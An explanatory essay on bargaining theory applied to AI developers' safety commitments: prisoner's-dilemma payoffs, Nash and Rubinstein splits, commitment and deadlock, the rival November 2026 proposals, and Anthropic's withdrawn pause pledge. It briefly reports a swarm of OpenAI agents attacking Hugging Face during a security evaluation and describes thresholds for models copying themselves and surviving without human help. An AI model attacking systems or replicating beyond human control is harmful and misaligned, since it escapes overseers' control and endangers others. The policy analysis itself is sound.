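# Bargaining over verifiable safety commitments among AI developers: commitment problems, deadlock and the offers that can break it

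## What AI developers bargain over and why agreement can fail

In bargaining over AI safety commitments, *frontier developers* try to settle how much *restraint* each will accept, and on whose terms. Frontier developers are the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Restraint is any limit that a developer accepts for safety at some disadvantage to itself, such as a delay, a test that a system must pass or a cap on capability. All the developers might be better off if all held back, but they may fail to agree, or agree and then fail to keep the agreement. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, these are separate failures, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

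### The parties and the kinds of restraint

Five companies do most of this bargaining. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models and went public in November 2026. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded, is Google's AI laboratory. Meta, which owns Facebook, trains its own models, and Elon Musk's xAI is now called SpaceXAI. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek complicate any deal that leaves them out.

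One restraint that AI developers bargain over is testing before training or release. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Hassabis wants an industry body to test frontier models before release, while Musk has suggested that competitors get early access to one another's models to look for security flaws. Developers can also delay their work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. A capability limit would stop developers from going past a set level of ability until they could show adequate safeguards. Developers could also give access to independent assessors. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's version, which uses *embedded evaluators*, outside safety assessors with access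 comparable to an employee's, including offices, access badges and company laptops.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the company's September pause as "a real competitive cost". Amodei, quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, called six weeks very substantial because the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI and Amodei's company both gain credit from having made a sacrifice, so their claims about its size deserve some caution. But if rivals are only a few months apart, a six-week delay can use up a good part of a lead.

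In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. That July leading developers made voluntary safety promises to the White House, and in September Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind, a pledge it has since withdrawn. Developers made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. On 12 September *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the project on 15 September. At the end of the month six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proposals for limits on 30 November, and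 on 3 December officials and signatories set dates for putting the accord into practice (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

### Why each developer races

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between restraint and *racing* (developing at full speed), without knowing the other's choice. Each developer's score for an outcome reflects everything that matters to it, including revenue, standing, and the risk of an accident that hurts everybody.

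| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore A's best reply whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race, and each gets 1. This outcome is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. It is a poor one, because each would get 3 if both restrained. Economists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

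The *disagreement point* is what each party gets without a deal, here 1 for A and 1 for B. The *surplus* is how much more the parties get in total with a deal than without one. Joint restraint is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and the race is worth 1 + 1 = 2, so the surplus is 4. Taking turns at racing would be worse than joint restraint, because the two developers get a total of only 4 when one races and the other restrains itself, so each would average 2 rather than 3.

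Nobody has measured these numbers. The conclusion that both developers race depends only on how the numbers rank, while the surplus of 4 depends on their size. Amodei's case for slowing down amounts to a claim that the real surplus is large. The Los Angeles Times quotes his view that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety.

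The order of the payoffs may also be wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes what he calls a race to the top, in which good practice by one company leads others to adopt it. As evidence, he reports that Anthropic asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If restraint won enough staff and customers, a lone restrainer might get 2 instead of 0. Holding back would then beat racing against a rival that races (2 against 1), and racing would remain the better choice only against a rival that holds back. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that its position there leads others to race for capability as well as for good practice.

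Amodei gives his own company's account, which covers practices that a rival can copy without falling months behind. He acknowledges that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he also considers self-regulation insufficient, because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. The order in the table is therefore a fair starting point for restraint that would set a developer back.

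### How a surplus gets split

The entry of 3 each is for an even deal, but actual terms can favour one side. An agreement may require the same delay of every company, which hurts one that was about to start training more than one that was not, or it may use a test that suits one company's models. Such terms divide the surplus between the companies, much as the price does in the sale of a house, so both may want a deal while each prefers the terms that favour it.

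In a simple model of bargaining, both sides name the share they want at the same moment, and if the shares add up to more than the whole, both get nothing. Rasmusen (2020) points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that this game has a continuum of equilibria. An even split is one, but so is 80–20, because if one side is certain to demand 80 per cent, the other does best by asking for 20. Something else must determine which division the sides reach, and economists mostly rely on two accounts of what that is.

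In 1950, John Nash set out conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. No other available deal should make one party better off without making the other worse off. The outcome should not depend on which party bears which name, or on the units used to measure each party's benefit. It should also stay the same if a division that nobody would have chosen is no longer available. Nash proved that the only rule meeting all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. With a surplus of 4, if A gains *g*, then B gains 4 − *g*, and the product is *g*(4 − *g*). This is largest with an even split, which gives 2 × 2 = 4, while a split of 3 and 1 gives 3. Each side therefore adds 2 to the 1 it would have without a deal, and ends up with 3.

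The result depends on the disagreement point. Suppose A is ahead, so that an all-out race would give A 2 and B nothing. The race is still worth 2 in total and the surplus is still 4, but splitting the surplus equally now leaves A with 4 and B with 2. The company that would do better without a deal also ends up with more under the deal, so every company has a reason to appear likely to do well in a race.

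Nash's rule leaves out how the parties get there. Ariel Rubinstein supplied a procedure in 1982. A proposes a split. B accepts, or refuses and makes its own proposal one round later, and they go on alternating for as long as it takes. Delay is costly: a party values a payoff that comes one round later at only *d* times its value now, where *d* lies between 0 and 1. Let *x* be the share that a proposer can keep. If B refuses, B becomes the proposer and keeps *x* in the next round, which is worth *dx* to it today. A therefore has to offer B *dx*, has no reason to offer more, and keeps the rest:

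*x* = 1 − *dx*, and so *x* = 1/(1 + *d*).

When *d* is 0.9, the first proposer gets 1/1.9, or 0.526 of the surplus. Of the surplus of 4, A gains about 2.11 and B about 1.89. As the parties grow more patient and *d* approaches 1, the advantage of going first shrinks and the division approaches Nash's equal split.

Impatience reduces a party's share more than going second does. If the two parties discount at different rates, the first proposer A gets (1 − *d*<sub>B</sub>)/(1 − *d*<sub>A</sub>*d*<sub>B</sub>) of the surplus, which is 0.71 when *d*<sub>A</sub> is 0.9 and *d*<sub>B</sub> is 0.8. Rasmusen mentions another interpretation of *d* that may suit AI developers better. If the parties are risk-neutral, *d* can stand for the chance that the talks survive to another round, so 0.9 means a one-in-ten risk that they collapse for good.

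### Why the standard model predicts no deadlock

In Rubinstein's model, B accepts A's first offer. Each side knows the size of the surplus and how much the other minds waiting, so A can work out the least that B will take, and B knows it cannot do better by refusing. Neither side would learn anything from delay, and neither is penalized for accepting less than it once hoped for. The deal is also binding, so once B accepts, both receive their shares and the game ends.

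*Deadlock*, a lasting failure to agree although some deal would leave every party better off, cannot occur in this model. Where it does occur, at least one of these assumptions must have failed, or the situation must differ from the model in some other way. One difference is that the model has two players and the industry has at least five. Rasmusen notes that Nash's conditions extend to any number of parties, but that there is no standard model of how more than two parties haggle. The number of parties matters in practice because a company that restrains itself under a pledge can still have rivals outside it. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the "Paris call", an international pledge on testing and early warnings, and that Google and Meta did not.

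In Rasmusen's own model, talks can fail even between two equal parties who know everything relevant. Each side picks a level of toughness. More toughness brings a larger share if the talks succeed but raises the risk that they break down. In his basic example, the risk of breakdown is the sum of the two toughness levels divided by 12, and each side's share of the surplus is its own toughness divided by that sum. Both sides choose 3, so they agree only half the time and split the surplus evenly when they do. With a surplus of 4, each can expect a gain of 1, compared with 2 if agreement were certain. The one-half risk depends on the formula he picked, and he shows that other formulas bring the risk close to zero. He also doesn't explain why toughness should both raise a party's share and endanger the talks.

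### Two problems with one name

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in the 1950s that agreement can fail because bargainers try to convince each other that they cannot retreat. A party makes a *commitment to a demand* by ensuring that it will suffer a penalty if it accepts less than a stated share or term. Dutta (2021), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models this idea with a penalty for backing down that grows with the amount conceded.

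If each side in that model demands 3 from a surplus of 4, the demands exceed the surplus by 2. A party that backs down gets the 1 its opponent has left, minus the cost of retreat. If retreat costs 0.5 for each unit conceded, the party ends up with 1 − (0.5 × 2) = 0, which is no better than having no deal in that round. If retreat costs more, backing down is worse than no deal, so both stick to their demands, although a split of 2 and 2 would have suited them both. Making retreat costly can still be sensible for each party, because Dutta finds that a party with a higher cost of retreat gets a better share in equilibrium. In his model the parties always settle eventually, sometimes after a delay, and those who know each other well enough to avoid wasteful outcomes settle at once. In a field where months matter, a delay may still do much of the harm that permanent deadlock would.

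Anthropic and OpenAI could run into this problem. On 30 November they published different terms for limiting capability, and a company that has told its staff, investors and Congress that its own approach is right has a reason not to adopt a rival's.

The other problem is keeping an agreement once it is made. A party makes a *commitment to perform* when it arranges to be worse off if it breaks its promise after the deal is made. Suppose that A and B have agreed on 3 each. Signing does not change their payoffs. A would still get 4 by racing while B holds back, which would leave B with 0, and both know this. Each may then refuse to sign a deal that it likes, or sign it and race. A penalty for breach would help if it were larger than 1, because racing against a restrained rival would then yield less than 3. If rivals noticed only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be larger than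 2.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of this difficulty. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. A rival considering a matching delay therefore has no assurance that Anthropic will continue to hold back after the six weeks. OpenAI describes the same uncertainty from a rival's position, saying that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

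The ability to commit therefore hinders deals over demands, which fail because the parties have bound themselves too tightly, but helps deals over performance, which fail because the parties cannot bind themselves tightly enough. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* makes the general point that credible commitments can stabilise agreements from which everyone gains and can also make threats more effective. The paper is about future AI systems, not the companies that build them, but it draws on a standard account of war between states, in which conflict is hard to avoid for ever because states cannot reliably commit to peace, even when they would prefer it. A chief executive's public vow can likewise help or hinder agreement. If breaking it would embarrass the company, a vow can make either "we will delay if you do" or "we will never accept your test" more believable.

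### Offers that cover less than the whole deal

Developers seldom offer one another a complete settlement. A *partial offer* covers only part of the dispute, or only the first step of a deal. Amodei's September plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to only the first step, the evaluators. Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same. In doing so, neither company agreed to limit how fast it develops AI.

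A *deadlock-breaking offer* changes what the other side stands to gain, what it believes or what it fears, so that holding out is no longer its best choice. The phrase is a working label, not a standard term in bargaining theory, which models these changes separately. In the payoff table, raising B's reward for joint restraint from 3 to more than 4 would remove B's temptation to race while A holds back. An offer can also change beliefs without changing payoffs. If B races only because it expects A to cheat, and A would be worse off if B caught it cheating, then opening A's premises to evaluators might change B's mind. A partial offer need not break a deadlock. Amodei calls evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace, which is a reason to want them first, but a rival can accept evaluators and continue to race openly.

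### Governments and other listeners

The companies also bargain with governments, and this changes what they can expect from one another. The lawyer Tam writes in *United States* that the Trump administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, and that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits and incident reports and create powers to shut systems down, but none had become law by late November 2026. Some states have gone further. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The Business Times judged that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections had made federal safety legislation more likely.

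In the table's terms, a law requiring all developers to show restraint would raise the disagreement point from 1 towards 3. A private deal would then add little, and a developer that expected such a law might reasonably lobby over its text instead of negotiating with rivals. A government that wants speed would instead discourage restraint. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* quotes Trump's answer to Amodei's warning: "whoever wins with AI wins."

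According to the same article, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a target valuation of $2 trillion when Amodei published his September essay, and the analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that public investors were being asked to pay for the company's credibility on safety. Such an essay is meant for shareholders, recruits and lawmakers as well as rivals, which is a reason to be careful with the companies' public statements. It can still be sincere, but its mixed audience makes it a poor match for an offer in Rubinstein's sense, which proposes a complete split and ends the game if the other side accepts. Musk replied to Amodei that "Dario is right", which commits xAI to nothing. Altman's reply about evaluators is much closer to an acceptance, because he named something OpenAI will do that outsiders can later check.

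## The rival proposals of November 2026 and the theory of incompatible demands

Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators settled one narrow point. On 30 November 2026, within hours of each other, the two companies published different answers to the wider question of how fast and how far AI should advance. The two proposals could be the opening demands of a negotiation that is about to stall, or two versions of much the same rule. Game theorists have a fairly precise account of how incompatible demands produce deadlock, but it applies only where a party loses something by backing down.

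### What Amodei asked Congress for

Amodei calls his plan "an early outline" of American legislation and bases it on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) gives much of the detail. Developers would assess risks before each new training run, before using a model inside the company and before selling it, and would report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological and cyber threats, dangers to national security and the risk that people lose control of them. A regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Amodei cites banking as a precedent for the embedded evaluators, because bank supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff.

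The speed limits concern *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Amodei wants to prevent the full version, in which no people are involved. A company that had trained a significantly more powerful model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. The agency in charge could lengthen the wait, and there would be narrow exemptions for safety work. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short and that progress could still accelerate dramatically under them (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026).

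Amodei describes two possible laws for pacing. One would cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. The other would forbid them from training or deploying a model above a certain level of capability until their safeguards had caught up. He prefers the second and would let the agency set the levels, so his plan doesn't specify them.

Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply. thezvi agrees on both points but doubts that the risk reports would constrain anyone who wanted to evade them. thezvi also contends that Anthropic has already written one framework for California's regulators and another that it really uses. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei pairs his rules with tighter controls on exports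 to China, because a larger American lead would let companies develop their models more carefully. The controls are meant to answer President Trump's objection that strict rules would let China close the gap.

### OpenAI's limit and its measure

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed two principles for shared standards. The first would limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, though the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they cross each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, OpenAI would look mainly at monitorability, meaning whether people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI's statement does not specify who would decide whether a company's safeguards were sufficient, or what would happen to a company that went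 ahead without meeting the requirement.

As its main yardstick OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations alongside it. A model reads a text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*<sub>i</sub>).

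A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. A perfect predictor scores 1, so lower is better.

UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. One possible reason is that models cut text into different tokens. Suppose that one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and gives each a probability of one quarter, while another splits it into 80 tokens and gives the whole passage the same probability. They predict the text equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second has a perplexity of 4<sup>100/80</sup>, or about 5.7. Scoring by the character would remove this difference, though the companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on. Perplexity can also miss abilities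 that a model gains in later training, when developers reward it for completing tasks and not for predicting text. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore restrain companies that rely heavily on later training less than it restrains others.

### Google DeepMind, the White House and Congress

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that, in a statement the same day, Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments on it. But Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as its head in August. In an interview published around the same time, Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement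 with the recent leap in Google's models and called being at the frontier "priority zero", but promised that people would continue to oversee the process.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would write rules to suit themselves. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. He had already offered an alternative in a September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, telling Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves if their unreleased models frightened them.

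Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want much stricter limits on AI than Amodei does. Common Dreams reports that their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

| | Main term | Measure | Enforcer |
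|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei** | A 60 to 90 day wait before a new model helps build the next; no passing capability thresholds without matching safeguards | Thresholds that an agency would choose | Federal agency and licensed auditors, with states free to go further |
| **Altman and Brockman** | Evolving limits on how far AI exceeds people; proof of safeguards at each threshold | Perplexity with other evaluations; monitorability at the first threshold | None named |
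| **Hassabis** | A global pact that humans always control AI | None named | Governments, in a manner still to be settled |
| **Sacks** | Companies slow down if they judge it necessary | Their own judgement | Product liability and customers |
| **Casar and Sanders** | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause | Whether AI surpasses human intellectual abilities | Federal law |

### How bargainers lock themselves in

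Schelling set out the idea of a locked-in demand in "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will go no higher than $16,000. Saying so proves nothing, but the buyer can make it true by signing an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $17,000 he would then gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would do better to walk away. A seller who sees the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept.

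A public statement can replace the bet. Schelling observed that governments sometimes stir up public opinion at home before international talks so that it keeps their negotiators from conceding. The tactic depends on the other side seeing the commitment and not having made one of its own. If the seller has bet that he will not accept less than $18,000, no price suits both, and they lose a sale that would have benefited them. Schelling recognised this danger but did not formally model why careful bargainers would run into it.

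Vincent Crawford's "A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining" (1982) shows how deadlock can occur between rational bargainers who both know how much there is to share. In his model, both sides make their demands at the same time, and each learns only afterwards, and privately, what backing down would cost it. Each then stands firm or retreats. Suppose that both have demanded 3 from the surplus of 4 in the payoff table. A side that retreats while the other stands firm gets 1 minus its cost, so any cost above 1 makes retreat worse than having no deal. If both turn out to have such high costs, they are stuck. Each knew that this could happen but may still have been right to demand 3, because the other side might have had a low cost and given way.

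The uncertainty does much of the work here. Abhinay Muthoo removed it in "A Bargaining Model Based on the Commitment Tactic" (1996), where both sides know from the start what retreat would cost each of them, and the cost grows with the amount conceded. If their demands clash, they settle by Nash's rule, counting the cost of retreat in each side's payoff. Let A lose *k*<sub>A</sub> for every unit by which it falls short of its demand, and let B lose *k*<sub>B</sub>. In equilibrium the two demands add up exactly to the surplus, so nobody has to retreat, and A's fraction of it is

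(1 + *k*<sub>A</sub>) / (2 + *k*<sub>A</sub> + *k*<sub>B</sub>).

If both parties lose the same amount per unit of retreat, they split the surplus evenly. If A loses 0.5 per unit and B loses nothing, A gets 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent, which is 2.4 of the surplus of 4. Known losses from retreating change each party's share, but the parties still reach a deal.

### When both sides try for everything

An attempt to commit to a demand can also fail. A board may overrule its chief executive, or the public may not care whether he keeps his word. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen studied this possibility in "Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining" (2008), where each side can try to make a binding demand at a small cost. If attempts always succeed, one possible outcome is that one side takes everything and the other doesn't resist. If attempts sometimes fail, that outcome is no longer stable.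 The side that was going to give in may as well make its own attempt and hope that its rival's fails, so both sides try to claim everything.

A simplified version leaves out the small cost. The surplus is 1. Each side may try to commit to demanding all of it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other. If only one side succeeds, it takes everything. If neither does, they split the surplus equally, and if both do, there is no deal.

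When both try, A takes everything with probability *q*(1 − *q*) and gets half with probability (1 − *q*)². It can therefore expect

*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)²/2 = (1 − *q*²)/2.

If only A tries, A expects *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, or (1 + *q*)/2. If only B tries, A gets half when B's attempt fails, so A expects (1 − *q*)/2. When *q* is 0.5, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| | B tries | B does not try |
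|---|---|---|
| **A tries** | A gets 0.375, B gets 0.375 | A gets 0.75, B gets 0.25 |
| **A does not try** | A gets 0.25, B gets 0.75 | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 |

Trying gives A 0.375 instead of 0.25 if B tries, and 0.75 instead of 0.5 if B does not. Trying is the better choice in both cases for any *q* between 0 and 1. The payoffs rank as they did for racing and restraint, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

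Deadlock has probability *q*², which is 25 per cent here. With a surplus of 4, each side expects 1.5 instead of 2. If attempts succeed nine times in ten, the probability of deadlock is 81 per cent and each side expects less than a tenth of the surplus. If they succeed one time in ten, the probability is 1 per cent. Deadlock would be more likely with more bargainers. If five companies all tried to lock in their demands with *q* at 0.5, and any two locked-in demands were enough to prevent a deal, the chance of deadlock would be 26 in 32, or about 81 per cent. The two-player model does not show whether all five would still want to try.

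In this example a side can demand only everything, and a successful commitment lasts forever. Dutta's model relaxes both assumptions. Its penalty for backing down grows with the amount conceded, so each side's demand affects how firmly the other can hold to its own. Suppose that retreat costs 1 per unit conceded, which is enough to keep both sides from giving way if each demands 3 from a surplus of 4. If A demands only 2.2 and B still demands 3, the demands exceed the surplus by 1.2. B would get 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 by retreating, which is better than the zero it would get from deadlock, while A would get 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 by retreating. A's moderate demand has therefore weakened B's commitment enough that B gives way, at least if this is their only chance to settle, and A gets 2.2.

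### Are the November positions locked in?

This matters for Anthropic and OpenAI only if retreating from their published proposals would hurt them. Both have made some sacrifices to support their ideas. Anthropic has delayed a training run by six weeks, and InfoCom reports that the company plans to try out a 14-day wait before using a new model for research on later ones, which is far shorter than the wait it wants in law. OpenAI has published its perplexity figures over time, although rivals could learn from them. But neither company has arranged to lose anything if it accepts the other's terms, as Schelling's buyer did when he arranged to forfeit $5,000 if he paid too much for the house.

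Their language is also loose. According to Common Dreams, Amodei intends to press for "as much of items 1-5 as possible", which concedes that he would accept less. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman calls OpenAI's limit a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Someone trying to convince a rival that he could not retreat would be unlikely to write this way. A negotiator who could retreat might still hold out to earn a reputation for stubbornness, but neither man seems to be doing that.

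Anthropic's recent lobbying suggests that it can move a long way from Amodei's position and survive. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the policy group LawAI, points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei's essay asks for nearly the opposite on both points. The draft did cause Anthropic some trouble. UA.News reports that it leaked and that one of the company's top lobbyists publicly promised to revise it. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills whatever its chief executive writes.

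A similar retreat might be more damaging now that Amodei has called passing these principles one of his top priorities. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much more, and Amodei may not know either until he sees how staff, investors and lawmakers react. This uncertainty is close to what Crawford assumes, and it is the best argument for taking the risk of locked-in demands seriously. Still, there is so little sign that either company has tried to bind itself that *q* is probably much closer to 0.1 than to 0.9.

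The two proposals are also largely compatible. OpenAI would require adequate safeguards before each threshold, which is very close to the version of pacing that Amodei prefers. One law could combine them by having an agency set thresholds using perplexity and other tests, require monitorability at the first threshold, and impose a wait before new models help build their successors. OpenAI has said nothing about enforcement, which leaves room for such a law, but it may have an objection that will emerge once Congress has a draft.

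One difference between the proposals is substantive. Altman and Brockman want a limit even on perfectly aligned systems, those that reliably do what people intend, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Amodei's essay argues for safeguards that keep pace and does not propose such a limit. A company whose safeguards had kept up could continue under Amodei's rule, but OpenAI's limit might still stop it, so the companies could eventually disagree about the limit.

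Even then, Anthropic and OpenAI would have more to trade than the parties in these models, who divide a single quantity so that one side's gain is the other's loss. They could bargain separately over the measure, the length of the wait and the choice of enforcer. If Anthropic cared most about legal enforcement and OpenAI most about the measure, each could give way on the term it valued less. Schelling noted that a bargainer can also help an opponent out of a commitment by interpreting it so that the opponent's move does not count as a concession. Phrases like "evolving limits" and "early outline" are vague enough to allow such interpretations.

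### Where demands do conflict

The waiting period may divide Google from Anthropic more than it divides Anthropic from OpenAI. A 90-day wait most sets back the company that gains the most from using its models to build better ones, and Kavukcuoglu says that Google now gains a great deal from doing so. The pact that Hassabis endorsed requires human control, which allows such a wait but does not require one. Google could therefore support everything Hassabis said and still oppose the 90-day wait central to Amodei's plan.

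Amodei and Sacks disagree more openly. Amodei holds that only a law can make every company comply, and Sacks wants the companies to slow down without one. Sacks also warned in September that demanding a preferred regulatory framework as a condition for slowing down would look like blackmail. He was describing a commitment to a demand, in which the companies withhold restraint until Washington meets it. The companies' conduct doesn't fit that description well, since both have accepted some restraint without a new law.

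Sacks argues that slowing down is good business for Anthropic and OpenAI, because they face large liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack and because customers already prefer predictable models. In the payoff table, this would mean that a company gains by holding back even when its rivals race, which could remove the bargaining problem altogether. He adds that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier, which would leave them few rivals to worry about. The duopoly claim looks weaker than it did in September because, according to Mathur, Google's newer models compete with the leaders at the top of industry benchmarks. If liability and customer preferences were enough to make slowing down profitable, it would also be hard to explain why OpenAI describes its September pause as a competitive disadvantage.

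The theory of locked-in demands probably fits elected politicians better than companies. Casar has told the public that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and has put his name to a bill that would do so. Supporters could punish him for accepting Amodei's waiting period instead, as the public punishes the negotiators in Schelling's account. But the bill's temporary pause would end once comprehensive federal rules existed, and a law like the one Amodei proposes might qualify. The bill's permanent ban would be much harder to reconcile with Amodei's plan.

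The companies' stated reasons for wanting common rules point to the problem of performance. Amodei doubts that every company would comply voluntarily, and OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind. Both worry that a rival will race while they hold back. Neither says it is refusing a deal because the other wants too large a share.

There may have been no negotiation to break down. VandeHei and Allen and UA.News both describe public statements made hours apart, and neither reports that the companies discussed terms with each other. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They would have wanted to cite any private talks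 they knew of, although plaintiffs seldom have access to a company's internal records when they first file. The antitrust suit also gives the companies a reason to keep addressing Congress and the public instead of each other.

The companies have other places to talk, including the planned standards body and the meetings on the White House accord. But no company has yet publicly refused a specific term that another proposed on 30 November. Bullock suggests getting a clear answer from Anthropic by writing the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and letting the company say publicly whether it supports it. Congress could put the same bill to OpenAI, which would then have to say who should enforce its limits.

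## Anthropic's pledge to pause and why it was withdrawn

A company that tells Congress which limits it would accept can later change its mind, as Anthropic already has about its best-known limit. In September 2023 it promised to stop building more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before its models had reached the levels at which keeping it would have been hardest. Because Anthropic had made the pledge alone, it had no terms to negotiate, and the only difficulty was keeping it.

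### What would have triggered a pause

Anthropic (2023) made the pledge in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American government's levels for handling dangerous biological material. Each higher level required tighter security and control over use. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them before it could meet the requirements for their level.

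Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already made possible. Anthropic had in mind catastrophes that caused thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks.

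Anthropic would test for these abilities every three months, and whenever effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method) had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give warning with a sixfold margin before the real danger. If a model set off a warning before ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic would stop training until it had either shown that the test was too cautious or put the security in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its own policy and pointed out that it was acting unilaterally.

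The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would first have to consult governments and make its case public as far as possible. Ordinary competition didn't qualify, and Anthropic added in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. But Anthropic's board could amend the whole policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body.

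### How rivals entered the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But it relaxed the testing requirements by allowing six months between rounds instead of three and dropping the fixed sixfold margin. In its log of the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) reports some small lapses. The company had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others.

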